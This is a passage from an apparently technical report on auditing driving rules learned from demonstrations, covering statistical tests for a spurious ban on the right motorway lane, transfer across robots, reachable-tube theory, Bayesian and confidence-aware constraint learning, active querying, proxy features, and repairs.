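| | Left lane, follower at 200 m | Right lane, follower at 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| **Left lane, follower at 300 m** | 44 | 50 |
| **Right lane, follower at 300 m** | 14 | 92 |

In 136 pairs the car chose the same lane both times, which is no evidence either way. In the other 64 its choice changed. It went left only with the distant follower in 50 of them, and only with the closer follower in 14. If the distance made no difference, each of these 64 pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side. The usual test statistic is

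$$z=\frac{50-14}{\sqrt{50+14}}=\frac{36}{8}=4.5$$

so the result is 4.5 standard deviations from an even split. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 140,000 tests.

A large $z$ means only that an effect exists, so the auditors should also report its size. The car went left in 94 scenes (47%) with the distant follower and in 58 (29%) with the closer one. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 25.

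These 200 pairs all come from one trained car, and a second training run might produce a car without the habit. It is better to repeat the test on, say, ten cars from separate runs and count how many lean each way. If the distance made no difference, the chance of all ten leaning the same way would be 1 in 512.

Two further checks help to identify the cause. The first is to make a sham change that crosses no threshold in the rule, such as moving the follower from 300 m to 290 m. If the car's choices change just as much, it is reacting to small disturbances in general. The second is to repeat the pairs with cars trained without the last clause. If the difference disappears, that clause was responsible.

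### What to record besides collisions

The published motorway results covered reward, collisions and leaving the road, none of which would reveal a lane preference. An audit needs measures that match the faults found by reading the rule:

| Measure | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of time in each lane, separately for light and dense traffic | Lane preference |
| Lane changes without overtaking, an exit or a hazard | Moving only to escape a penalty |
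| Moments when the rule forbids every lawful option | Blocked options |
| Speed changes as a vehicle comes up behind | Running away from a tailgater |
| Distance at which the car starts braking for a queue | Reluctance to go below 74 km/h |

Blocked options need the most care because they don't show up in the car's path. On a clear motorway with two lanes in each direction, the right lane is the only lawful one, but the last clause forbids it. A car that stays there and incurs the penalty looks normal from outside. The auditors therefore have to check at every time step which lanes the rule allows and which the standard allows.

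The scenes should also include situations that are rare in or missing from the recordings, such as empty roads and queues of stopped vehicles. The other vehicles should react to the car, which they did not do in the published test.

### New tasks and new robots

A rule can pass all of these tests under the conditions it was learned in and fail when those conditions change. The robot experiments by Baert and colleagues show how much the results can change. A simple robot and a car-like robot with two driven wheels each had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards and, in a second task, push a box to the goal. Each cell gives the reward, with the cost under the true constraint in brackets, averaged over ten training runs.

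| Rules learned from | Simple robot, Goal | Simple robot, Push | Car, Goal | Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, Goal | 13.9 (27.9) | 0.6 (54.5) | 4.9 (35.1) | 0.7 (47.4) |
| Simple robot, Push | 0.5 (4.5) | 0.6 (26.2) | 0.1 (6.5) | 0.4 (18.7) |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 (41.0) | 0.9 (50.3) | 15.1 (33.7) | 0.7 (48.7) |
| Car, Push | 0.1 (13.9) | 0.5 (25.7) | 0.3 (14.4) | 0.5 (24.6) |

As noted earlier, rules from the Push task were too strict for the Goal task, but rules from the Goal task were too lax for Push. Under rules from the Goal task, the cost in Push roughly doubled for both robots, from 26.2 to 54.5 for one and from 24.6 to 48.7 for the other.

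The Push demonstrations were poor. Even with the true constraints, the training program barely learned to push the box, and its robots earned a reward of about 0.6. A robot that makes little progress encounters few situations, and the tree forbids the rest, which is probably why these rules came out so strict. A strict rule can therefore be a sign of weak demonstrators as well as of a dangerous task. Auditors also can't use the reward in the Push columns to detect false prohibitions, since it had almost no room to fall.

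Baert and colleagues conclude that rules transfer best between different robots on the same task. This holds for the table as a whole, but it depends on the direction of transfer. Rules from the car reduced the simple robot's reward only slightly, whereas rules from the simple robot cut the car's reward by two thirds, from 15.1 to 4.9, with almost no change in cost. The simple robot's printed rule includes limits on speed and acceleration, which may describe how that robot moves rather than where the hazards are.

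Anwar and colleagues had more success in moving a constraint from a four-legged robot to a simple one, partly because they chose features for the constraint that suited both robots. The four-legged robot has measurements that the simple one lacks, so they retrained the constraint network on position alone. The true rule was a limit on position, which means the same thing for any robot. Both the imitation method they used for comparison and a plain classifier that learned to tell the expert's trips from the agent's forbade too much on the new robots, and neither constraint led to any violations. A violation rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a constraint is correct, because a constraint that forbids nearly everything also achieves it.

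The convex-hull method of Lindner and colleagues stayed safe in harder transfers. They first tested it on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain squares. During learning, one move in five went in a random direction, but in the test every move went as intended. The agents kept to the limits across 100 random seeds, while an idealised imitation method, which reused the best demonstrated policy, broke them once the moves became reliable. At the simulated junction, the method learned the constraint among very defensive drivers, and the car stayed safe when tested among very aggressive ones.

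This is because the hull's safety guarantee holds however the other drivers behave. But it doesn't ensure that the car will make progress, since aggressive traffic may put every point in the hull out of reach and leave the car waiting at the junction. The demonstrations were also synthetic, generated by a program that optimised simulated drivers under the true limits.

### Learning where failure becomes inevitable

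A learned constraint can also change its meaning when used on a different vehicle. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, if everything goes well, a constraint learner recovers a set containing both the failure itself, such as the position of a tree, and the states from which the demonstrator's vehicle can no longer avoid hitting it.

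Let $F$ be the set of failure states, in which the car has hit the tree. Let $B$ be the set of states from which the car will end up in $F$ whatever it does, including $F$ itself. Control engineers call $B$ the *backward reachable tube* of $F$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An expert who never enters $F$ never enters $B$ either, because every path through $B$ leads to $F$.
2. An expert who avoids $B$ also avoids $F$, because $F$ is part of $B$.
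3. "Avoid $F$" and "avoid $B$" therefore have the same best policies, and no demonstration can tell the two instructions apart.
4. The learner compares the expert with an agent that has no constraint and acts partly at random, so this agent visits every state. The best way to tell the two apart is to give each state $s$ the score
$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$
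where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state.
5. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert also acts partly at random, it visits every state outside $B$. The score is then infinite in exactly the states that make up $B$, and these are the states the learner forbids.

The last step describes an ideal case, because real drivers never visit many of the safe states. Demonstrations of many tasks reduce this problem, as they did for Kim and colleagues.

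The proof by Qadri and colleagues also has a gap. They define $B$ using the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind from the wrong side, but the proof treats failure from $B$ as certain. An expert who was lucky with the wind could cross part of $B$ unharmed.

For example, suppose a vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle with no room to steer around it. A vehicle that brakes at $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, which is 90 m for a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² and 56 m for a car that brakes at 8 m/s². A constraint learned from the truck's driver forbids being closer than 90 m at that speed. If the car follows the same constraint, it has to start braking 34 m earlier than it needs to.

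Qadri and colleagues tested the main result with two versions of a simulated car that steered around a circular obstacle in a changing wind. The agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. They trained about 200 experts per version, each with its own start and goal, and applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to the demonstrations. They separately calculated the true $B$ for each version with a numerical solver.

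The learned constraints resembled the calculated sets. The forbidden area was close to the obstacle for the agile car and larger for the sluggish car, although the obstacle was the same size. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts rarely visited. They point out that earlier research mostly used agile robots, for which $B$ and $F$ are nearly the same, so the difference was easy to miss.

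Qadri and colleagues derived mathematically that a nimble vehicle under a constraint learned from a sluggish one will be more cautious than it needs to be, but they did not train a car to confirm this. The problem is milder in the reverse case. If the demonstrator's vehicle is so agile that $B$ equals $F$, a sluggish vehicle can use the constraint without extra caution, as long as its planner looks far enough ahead to brake in time. If the demonstrator's vehicle is only moderately agile, some needless caution can remain.

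Auditors can check whether a rule's caution is left over from an older vehicle by giving the simulated car better brakes. If the car keeps the same distance, but shortens it once they remove the gap clause, the clause reflects the older vehicle's limits. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only what all of them forbid. They also suggest using features that don't depend on how the vehicle handles, such as position, which Anwar and colleagues used.

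### When the reward is learned as well

All of these tests need a reward, and nobody knows the reward that real motorway drivers pursue. Auditors might try to learn it from the same recordings. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows when a reward learned this way can be trusted under new conditions. The paper assumes that the constraints are known and the reward is not, which is the reverse of constraint learning.

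A small example from their paper, retold here with lanes, shows the difficulty. A driver may use the left lane at most 75% of the time. The left lane is worth 2 units and the right lane 0. The driver chooses partly at random, following the exponential formula from earlier sections. Without the limit, the driver would go left 88% of the time, so the limit reduces this to exactly 75%.

If the learner's model leaves out the limit, the reward that fits the 75% makes the left lane worth $\ln 3\approx1.1$ units more. The model still predicts 75% after the limit is lifted, when the true figure is 88%. If the model includes the limit, the recordings only establish that the difference is at least 1.1. A difference of 5 reproduces them perfectly but leads the model to predict over 99% once the limit is lifted.

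Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this problem is general. If a learned reward gives the right behaviour for every small change in how actions affect the state, and for every level of the constraints, it must equal the expert's reward, except for a constant added everywhere. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an expert who chooses partly at random. If the learner may pick any reward, the demonstrations determine the reward this precisely only in trivial problems with a single state.

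They also give a condition that is enough to recover the expert's reward exactly:

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi$$

Here $\Phi$ contains the features used to write the reward. $\Xi$ contains the constraint costs and all the bonuses that leave behaviour unchanged because the agent gains them on reaching a state and loses them on leaving it. The condition means that no combination of reward features can reproduce anything in $\Xi$. A reward with a term for using the right lane fails this condition if one of the constraints limits use of that lane, because the term and the limit can replace each other.

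In a grid of 36 squares, they learned rewards from an expert's exact behaviour and then lifted the constraints. A reward with features only for the 20 edge squares met the condition, and the resulting policy had almost no loss compared with the expert's. A reward with a feature for every square did not meet the condition, but the loss was only 0.0017. At least in this experiment, knowing the constraints mattered much more than meeting the condition, since ignoring them during learning led to losses of 0.29 and 0.59.

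The theorem doesn't cover learned constraints, but it matters when comparing cars with and without the rule. If auditors learn a reward from motorway recordings without accounting for constraints, the reward will already penalize whatever the drivers avoided. The car without the rule will then avoid the right lane too, and the last clause will appear to make no difference. A simple reward written by hand, such as one for progress along the road, is less realistic but safer for this test.

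### Benchmarks with known constraints

When researchers don't know the true constraint, they usually invent one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this for the test problems in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, they added a known constraint to a simulator, trained artificial experts to obey it and collected the experts' trips as demonstrations. They normally discarded any trip that broke the constraint.

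The benchmark includes grids, five simulated robots with limits on position, and motorway scenes with limits on speed and distance. The motorway traffic comes from real recordings in highD, but the demonstrators are artificial. The benchmark scores agents trained under the learned constraint on how often they break the true one and how much reward they collect before their first violation.

Such a benchmark can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, which is a good reason not to use that method on harder data. Researchers can also change the conditions in a controlled way to see which changes a method can handle. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues has versions with rule-breaking demonstrators, random disturbances and several constraints at once.

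Success on a simulated test is much weaker evidence about real drivers. The artificial experts pursue the same reward that the learner receives and have no customs, tastes or fear of trucks, so if they avoid a rewarding place, the constraint is almost always the reason. Liu and colleagues write that when no expert visits a place, it is reasonable to infer that the place is unsafe. They ensured this in their simulators by putting most of the limits where the robots would otherwise earn the most reward.

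The scores can also fail to reflect a false prohibition, because it lowers the second score only if it reduces reward. A car that needlessly keeps left without losing speed gets a perfect score on both.

Auditors could make the benchmark more like the motorway example by giving the artificial experts a habit as well as a constraint. For example, the experts could lose points for driving behind trucks, while the learner's reward leaves out that penalty. The true constraint would allow driving in the right lane, so if the learned constraint prohibited it, the auditors would know that the prohibition was false and came from the experts' habit of avoiding trucks.

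## Tracing a suspect rule to its data and asking for what is missing

Suppose a test car avoids the right lane and returns to it once the auditors delete the last motorway clause. The auditors then know what the clause does, but not why the tree learned it. Drivers may have often chosen not to use the right lane on a clear road, or they may rarely have had the chance. The auditors can often tell which from the recordings. When they can't, they need new demonstrations or answers from people.

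### Counting opportunities

The auditors start with two counts: how many drivers could have entered the forbidden region, and how many did.

| | Hardly any of them did | Most of them did |
|---|---|---|
| **Many could have** | Drivers avoided it, for whatever reason | The learner made an error |
| **Few could have** | The recordings settle nothing | The region is probably allowed, but rare |

Auditors can easily count how often drivers entered the suspect region, but they need to define what counts as an opportunity to enter it. One reasonable definition is that the driver could have reached the region safely within a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues' program, which varies short stretches of a demonstration and predicts where each variation leads, could help identify these opportunities. The auditors would count the demonstrations with a safe variation that ends in the suspect region, whether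 or not that variation earns more reward.

For the lane clause, the auditors first have to restate the conditions in terms of fixed lanes, because "the lane to the left" is the second lane for a car in the right lane but the third lane for a car in the second. An opportunity is then a moment when the second lane has no other vehicle within 326 m behind or 345 m ahead, and the right lane has none within 220 m behind. Drivers in either of these two lanes at such a moment had the opportunity, and those in the right lane took it.

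The camera's view was too short to check this directly, but the drone kept filming, so the auditors can draw a line across the road and note when each vehicle crosses it. At 33 m/s, a vehicle covers 326 m in 9.9 seconds and 345 m in 10.5 seconds. If nobody crossed the line in the second lane during the 10.5 seconds before a car or the 9.9 seconds after it, that lane was probably clear. The window has to depend on the other vehicle's speed, since a truck at 80 km/h takes 14.7 seconds to cover 326 m. This check assumes that vehicles hold their speed outside the picture, which is reasonable in light traffic.

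### How much zero visits can prove

Suppose the auditors find $n$ independent opportunities and nobody took one. If the true share of drivers who would take it is $p$, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the recordings at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 52 opportunities, $p_{\max}$ is 5.6%, so as many as one driver in 18 might use the right lane even if none does so in the data. With 3,000 opportunities, it is 0.1%. The two scenario sets in the motorway study have these sizes, but the bounds apply only if every scenario contains one opportunity.

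The real number is probably much smaller. In highD, only 1,521 of about 110,000 vehicles never had another vehicle in view ahead of them. If the clear roads the clause describes are about as rare, 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles would include about 41 with an opportunity, and 52 would include fewer than one on average. With 41 opportunities and no visits, the true share could still be 7%.

Counting video frames instead of drivers makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. At 25 frames per second, a vehicle that stays in view for 13.6 seconds appears in 340 frames, so 52 vehicles give 17,680 frames. With that number, the formula gives a bound of 0.017%, about 330 times too low. A driver who is in the left lane in one frame is almost certain to be there in the next, so the extra frames add very little evidence.

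A standard correction divides the number of observations $N$ by a factor that depends on how alike they are:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. With 340 frames per vehicle and a correlation of 0.9, the 17,680 frames carry about as much information as 58 independent ones. Drivers in the same recording also resemble each other, since they share the traffic, the weather and the road. With 3,000 drivers, 50 from each of 60 recordings, even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective sample size to about 870 and raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.34%.

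If nobody entered the region, the data contain no variation from which to estimate $\rho$. The auditors can borrow a value from similar behaviour, such as driving in the right lane in moderate traffic.

For limits on speed and distance, there is a further test of whether anyone was held back. In optimisation, each limit has a *multiplier*, which measures how much reward the agent would gain if the limit moved slightly. For the best possible behaviour, the multiplier $\lambda_t$ and the constraint value $c_t$ at time $t$ satisfy

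$$\lambda_t\,c_t=0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad c_t\le 0$$

When the driver is well inside the limit, $c_t$ is below zero, so the multiplier must be zero and the limit has no effect. Zhang and colleagues train their network to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions. The conditions imply that an auditor should find some drivers at or very near a real limit. Many hurried drivers settling at a gap of 20 m would support a rule that forbids gaps below 19 m, though 19 m may be a habit rather than a limit. This test doesn't work for lanes, because drivers keep to the middle of a lane whether or not the next one is forbidden.

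### Refitting on subsets

If the counts show that drivers did avoid the region, the next step is to retrain the learner on parts of the data. The learned thresholds will change each time, so looking for the same clause in each new rule is unreliable. A more reliable check is to fix a set of, say, 1,000 lawful states with a car in the right lane of a clear road and record the share that each new rule forbids.

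The share can change simply because a subset is smaller, so each refit needs to be compared with refits on random subsets of the same size. These subsets should consist of whole recordings, so that similar drivers stay together. The comparison matters most when leaving out the site that supplied 37 of the 60 recordings (62%).

Refitting on "cars without trucks" can mean either dropping the trucks as demonstrators or keeping only moments with no truck nearby. The first makes a density-based learner more likely to forbid the right lane, whatever the original cause. Only the second tests whether trucks caused the rule, because it removes the car drivers' reason for avoiding the lane.

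| Explanation of the lane clause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cars avoid slow trucks | The prohibition disappears when no truck is nearby |
| Drivers use the legal exception for the middle lane | It appears on three-lane roads but not on two-lane ones |
| One site is unusual | It disappears without that site, but not without an equal number of random recordings |
| The camera's view is too short | It survives those refits but disappears when distances come from crossing times |
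| The sample is too small | It comes and goes between random subsets |
| Drivers share a rule or a habit | It survives every refit, including the one with corrected distances |

Refitting on light traffic alone cannot show whether the first explanation or a shortage of clear roads in the data is responsible for the clause. Light traffic has fewer trucks to avoid, but it also gives clear roads a larger share of the examples, and either change could remove the clause. Comparing two-lane and three-lane roads can also test whether the odd clauses for the second lane come from two-lane roads. If they do, the clauses should disappear when only three-lane recordings remain.

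Sometimes the groups have no labels. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and others that sorts the demonstrations without them. It estimates how probable each trip would be for each type of driver, assigns the trip to the most probable type, and learns a separate constraint for every type. The highD files already mark trucks, so the method would be more useful for unlabelled differences, such as between hurried and patient driving. But splitting the data also leaves larger gaps in each group's demonstrations. If the patient drivers never overtook, their constraint could forbid the left lane.

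### Which demonstrations are responsible

Refits can test only the causes that somebody has thought of. *Data attribution* starts from the suspect result and gives each demonstration a score for its share in it. The simplest score comes from leaving out one trip at a time:

$$a_i=L(D)-L(D\setminus i)$$

$D$ is the full set of demonstrations, $D\setminus i$ is the set without trip $i$, and $L$ is the share of the 1,000 test states that the resulting rule forbids. A positive score means the trip made the rule stricter.

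A neural network takes too long to retrain for every trip, so researchers approximate the effect. An *influence function* estimates how some output $f$ would change if trip $i$ had slightly more weight in training:

$$-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the network's error on trip $i$, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. For a policy that imitates drivers, $f$ could be the probability that the car moves left in a particular scene. Tracing a policy trained under a learned constraint takes two stages, because the demonstrations affect the policy only through the constraint. The auditors would first find which part of the constraint causes the lane change, and then which trips shaped that part.

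Attribution scores can miss the kind of fault this audit is meant to find. If a thousand drivers behaved alike, leaving out any one of them barely changes the learned rule, so every driver's score is near zero even though the group is responsible for the rule. Scoring whole groups, such as all trips from one site, avoids this problem. A more basic problem is that a false prohibition often comes from trips nobody recorded, which cannot be scored.

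The auditors can also reverse the procedure, adding artificial trips in the right lane until the prohibition disappears. One such trip is enough with Scobee and Sastry's learner, but a density-based tree might need hundreds. The number needed is a rough estimate of how many real trips to collect.

### Constraints that come with a probability

Some learners report how sure they are, which could tell auditors where to look first. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best constraint with a *posterior distribution*, which gives every candidate constraint a probability in the light of the demonstrations $D$:

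$$P(C,\lambda\mid D)\ \propto\ P(D\mid C,\lambda)\,P(C,\lambda)$$

$C$ is a set of forbidden states, $\lambda$ is the penalty for entering them, and $P(C,\lambda)$ is the probability given to $C$ and $\lambda$ before looking at the data. Liu and colleagues explain that the program repeatedly draws a candidate $C$ and $\lambda$, works out how a mostly rational agent would behave under them, and calculates how probable the demonstrations would be if that agent had produced them. The method suits problems with a limited number of separate states, and extending it to continuous states is still difficult.

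The posterior represents the ambiguity of constraint inference. In the earlier example of a shortcut across five unvisited squares, 31 sets of prohibitions could explain why nobody took it. If all 31 are equally likely beforehand, each square has a 52% chance of being forbidden, because it belongs to 16 of them. A learner that returns only one answer would pick a square without reporting this uncertainty.

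But the program calculates the posterior assuming that the reward is correct. Suppose no rule forbids the right lane, but trucks make it worth 10 units less to drivers, so they all stay on the left. Before seeing any data, the program assigns a 50% probability to a rule against the right lane. The table shows the probability of that rule after the program sees the data, under the exponential model of choice from earlier sections. A reward that leaves out trucks rates the two lanes equally.

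| Drivers, all on the left | Reward leaves out trucks | Reward includes trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 52 | Over 99.99% | 50.1% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.99% | 53.4% |

The program's estimate correctly remains uncertain with the complete reward, because drivers would have avoided the lane anyway. If the reward is incomplete, the program assigns a probability close to 1 to a prohibition that doesn't exist, and more data pushes that probability higher. Low uncertainty therefore doesn't rule out a bias that all the drivers share.

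### Choosing the confidence in advance

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let designers set a confidence level before training. Their program treats the safety of a trip as the unknown share of people who would judge it safe. It describes that share with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates. A neural network compares the trip with each demonstration and adds fractional counts for "safe" and "unsafe". At 90% confidence, the trip's score is the value that the true share has a 90% chance of exceeding.

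Given an even starting assumption and no counts for "unsafe", that score is 0.56 with three counts for "safe" and 0.93 with thirty. So at a fixed confidence level, more demonstrations loosen the constraint.

In experiments on a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, robots earned more reward with 300 demonstrations than with 100. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced violations but also the reward. If the reward is too low at the chosen confidence, the designers know they need more demonstrations.

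At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of trips broke the true rule in four of five robot tasks. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues present this as agreement with the chosen confidence level, but that level is the probability that the learned rule is strict enough, which the violation rate doesn't measure. They also tested the network's probabilities directly against 500 labelled trips. The network did better than an earlier method in four tasks and about equally well in the fifth.

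The main problem for an audit of false prohibitions is that the confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is *at least as strict* as the true one. A rule that forbids everything would therefore have 100% confidence, and raising the confidence level reduces missed prohibitions but adds false ones. (The direction is easy to confuse. The paper's driving example describes a learned minimum gap that is probably smaller than the true one, which would make the learned rule too lax.) An auditor could instead train at a low confidence level, such as 10%. The prohibitions that remain have the most support in the data, and those that disappear are the first to investigate.

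This uncertainty comes only from the limited number of demonstrations. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues list the assumption that experts never err as a limitation of their method and of the field. If every driver avoids trucks, more recordings narrow the Beta distribution without removing that habit.

A 2024 method by Xu and Liu, which Liu and colleagues also describe, measures what the learner could still gain from data. It creates several versions of the constraint network by randomly switching off parts of it, and asks each for the probability that a trip is allowed. The measure is

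$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

where $p_m$ is the answer of version $m$, $\bar p$ is the average answer, and $H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 0 for certainty. If half the versions answer 0 and half answer 1, the average is 50% and $I$ is 1 bit, so a label for this trip would teach the learner a lot. If all of them answer 50%, $I$ is 0: the versions agree that the outcome is a toss-up.

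The measure is also 0 if every version is sure that the right lane is forbidden. All the versions learned from the same drivers, so a shared bias gives them no reason to disagree. Xu and Liu reduce the uncertainty by generating extra trips and labelling them as allowed or forbidden. That may help the network to fill gaps sensibly, but a generated trip is no evidence of what real drivers do on an empty road. (A separate part of the method deals with chance in how situations develop.)

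### Demonstrations that test the boundary

Instead of waiting for the missing situation to turn up, auditors can ask for it. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose the start and the goal of each new demonstration so that the route will reveal something. They model the constraint with a *Gaussian process*, a method that fits a smooth function to data and also gives its uncertainty at every point. The program repeats these steps:

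1. Find the points where the demonstrations press against the unknown boundary, and estimate which way the boundary faces there.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to these points and draw several plausible constraints from it.
3. On the boundary of each plausible constraint, find the point where the uncertainty is greatest.
4. Choose a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that the shortest permitted route probably runs along the boundary there.
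5. Collect the new demonstrations and add them to the data.

Step 4 uses two layouts, because the program doesn't know whether the obstacle bulges outwards or curves inwards at that point.

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with a program that chose starts and goals at random. For a simulated vehicle steering around three differently shaped obstacles, they checked 2,500 points per obstacle. On the hardest obstacle, their method misjudged 11 points and the random program misjudged 127. For a simulated quadcopter, their method was 99.2% accurate and the random program was 94.2% accurate. Most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles, where random routes seldom go.

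The demonstrations came from a route-planning program that always looked for a short path, so the results do not show how well the method works with people's habits. Starts and goals also needed only an estimated 55% probability of being safe, or 30% in one case, which is an acceptable risk in a simulator but not for volunteers on a motorway.

For the lane clause, the auditors could put drivers in a simulator on an empty two-lane road, with an exit on the right a few kilometres ahead as the goal. A driver who settles in the right lane long before the exit shows that the lane is usable. If everyone waits until the last moment to move over, the reason could be a rule or a habit, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which.

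### Asking whether something is acceptable

A direct question avoids the need to interpret behaviour. The 2022 work by Lindner and colleagues that compared penalties with constraints also includes a method for choosing questions. A designer has a fixed list of controllers, which are finished driving programs, and knows how much reward each one earns. Whether people find a controller acceptable is unknown and expensive to ask. The method assumes that acceptability depends on a weighted sum of the controller's features, and it works in rounds:

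1. Keep a list of controllers that might still turn out to be the best acceptable one.
2. Ask about the controllers whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty about those on the list.
3. Use the answers to estimate the weights, with a confidence interval for each controller.
4. Remove controllers that are clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, and any that earn less than the best one known to be acceptable.
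5. When the list is empty, recommend the best acceptable controller.

The program doesn't try to learn the whole constraint, so it wastes few questions on options that nobody would choose. In an artificial test, adding irrelevant features did not increase the number of questions it needed, whereas simpler methods needed more. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to $d/C^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is how far the closest controller lies from the boundary of what is acceptable, so halving $C$ can quadruple the number of questions.

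In a driving simulation with computer-generated yes-or-no answers, the method needed about 100,000 questions to find the right controller with a 95% guarantee, which would take about 278 hours at ten seconds per question. With narrower confidence intervals chosen by trial and error, it needed only about 1,000 questions, or just under three hours. This version has no guarantee, but in the tests it always found the right controller when the intervals were above a certain width.

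An auditor checking one suspect clause needs to ask far fewer questions, because they have no list of controllers to search. They can still borrow the idea of asking only when the answer would change what the car does.

### The question that would settle the lane clause

For the motorway rule, the question could be:

> A motorway has two lanes in your direction. It is dry and light, and no other vehicle is within 500 m. You are driving at 120 km/h in the right lane. May you stay there?

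Each detail removes a complication. With two lanes, the exception for the middle lane doesn't apply. With nobody nearby, there are no trucks to avoid and no dense traffic. A distance of 500 m in every direction satisfies all the traffic conditions of the last clause, and the speed breaks no other clause. The question is about what a driver *may* do, because asking what people prefer would let their habits affect the answers again.

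If the answer is yes, the clause is a false prohibition, whatever caused it. German law requires drivers to keep right here, so one traffic lawyer can answer the question. To learn where the clause came from, the auditors can ask ordinary drivers whether they *would* stay. If most would, the recordings don't reflect how they drive, and the most likely cause is the camera's short view. If most would move left, they have a habit that the reward doesn't account for.

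The auditors should not simply add the answer to the same calculation as the recordings. Suppose each person asked has a 5% chance of being wrong, so that each "yes" divides the odds of a prohibition by 19. In the truck example, ten drivers produced odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of a prohibition. Three independent "yes" answers would change the odds to about 7 to 1 against. But with 3,000 drivers, it would take more than 700 such answers to reach even odds, because the program counts each driver's dislike of trucks as separate evidence of a rule. When a few clear answers contradict thousands of recordings, the auditors should check the reward and the features before they ask anyone else.

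## Repairing the rule and checking the audit

If a traffic lawyer confirms that the car may stay in the right lane, the quickest repair is to delete the last motorway clause. This lifts the ban on the right lane when the road is clear, but the rule still treats the two lanes differently. In the formula that Baert and colleagues printed, other clauses require a gap of 29.48 m to the vehicle ahead when the car is in the right lane and nobody is close behind, but only 18.83 m when it is in the left lane of a two-lane road. A car 25 m behind another would still break the rule in the right lane but not in the left.

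Deleting the clause also removes prohibitions that were correct by accident. In light traffic, the last clause forbade a gap of 32 m in the right lane, which is too short at 120 km/h for a reaction time of one second. No remaining clause forbids it. Auditors can find such losses by using a solver to search for states that both the standard and the old rule forbid but the new rule allows. The right response is a better distance rule, since banning a whole lane is a poor way to prevent tailgating.

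The deletion also lasts only until somebody retrains the learner. The same recordings would produce the same clause, or one like it.

### How a bias returns through other features

If the designers go further and remove the distance to the right road edge from the features, the tree can still forbid the right lane on a road of known width. The distance to the left edge gives the same information there, so the tree can forbid large distances from the left edge instead.

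Research on discrimination has dealt with this problem for years. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) explain why removing gender from a data set does not stop a program from treating men and women differently. Other features, such as the name on a CV or a browsing history, can reveal it. They call such features *proxies* and measure their strength by training a classifier to predict the removed attribute from the remaining features. The classifier's score, the *AUC*, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Auditors can do the same by predicting from the other nine features whether a car is in the right lane. If the AUC is close to 1, those features still reveal the lane, and removing the distance to the right edge achieved very little.

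The classifier should use all the remaining features together. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are features that reveal the attribute only in combination. Checking one feature at a time would miss the complex proxies.

Ceccon and colleagues also tried removing the strongest proxies one by one. On the motorway, that would soon remove the distance to the left edge, which the rule needs to keep the car on the road.

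In their experiments with programs that sort people into categories, a shortage of examples from a disadvantaged group did less harm than researchers usually assume, while proxies combined with biased labels did much more. The finding about shortages does not carry over to a constraint learner, because it infers prohibitions from a shortage of examples.

### Matching the repair to the cause

A lasting repair has to change whatever led the learner to the clause.

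| Cause | Repair | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers avoid slow trucks | Add the delay behind trucks to the reward, or trucks to the features | Somebody has to estimate how much drivers mind |
| The camera's view is too short | Work out distances from crossing times, and mark the rest as unknown | Fewer usable moments |
| The data contain few clear roads | Record more of them, including tasks that need the right lane | Time and money |
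| One site dominates | Give every site equal weight | Oddities of small sites count for more |
| All drivers share a habit | Give a written rule priority | Works only where the standard is clear |
| The tree cuts off rare driving | Use a shallower tree | May lose wanted prohibitions |

Adding the missing reason to the reward works well for a learner such as Scobee and Sastry's, as in the two-lane example, though overstating the dislike of trucks could hide a real lane closure. The repair does nothing for the one-class tree, which uses the reward only to prune clauses. A car on a clear road meets no trucks, so it would still use the right lane in training, and the pruning step would keep the clause.

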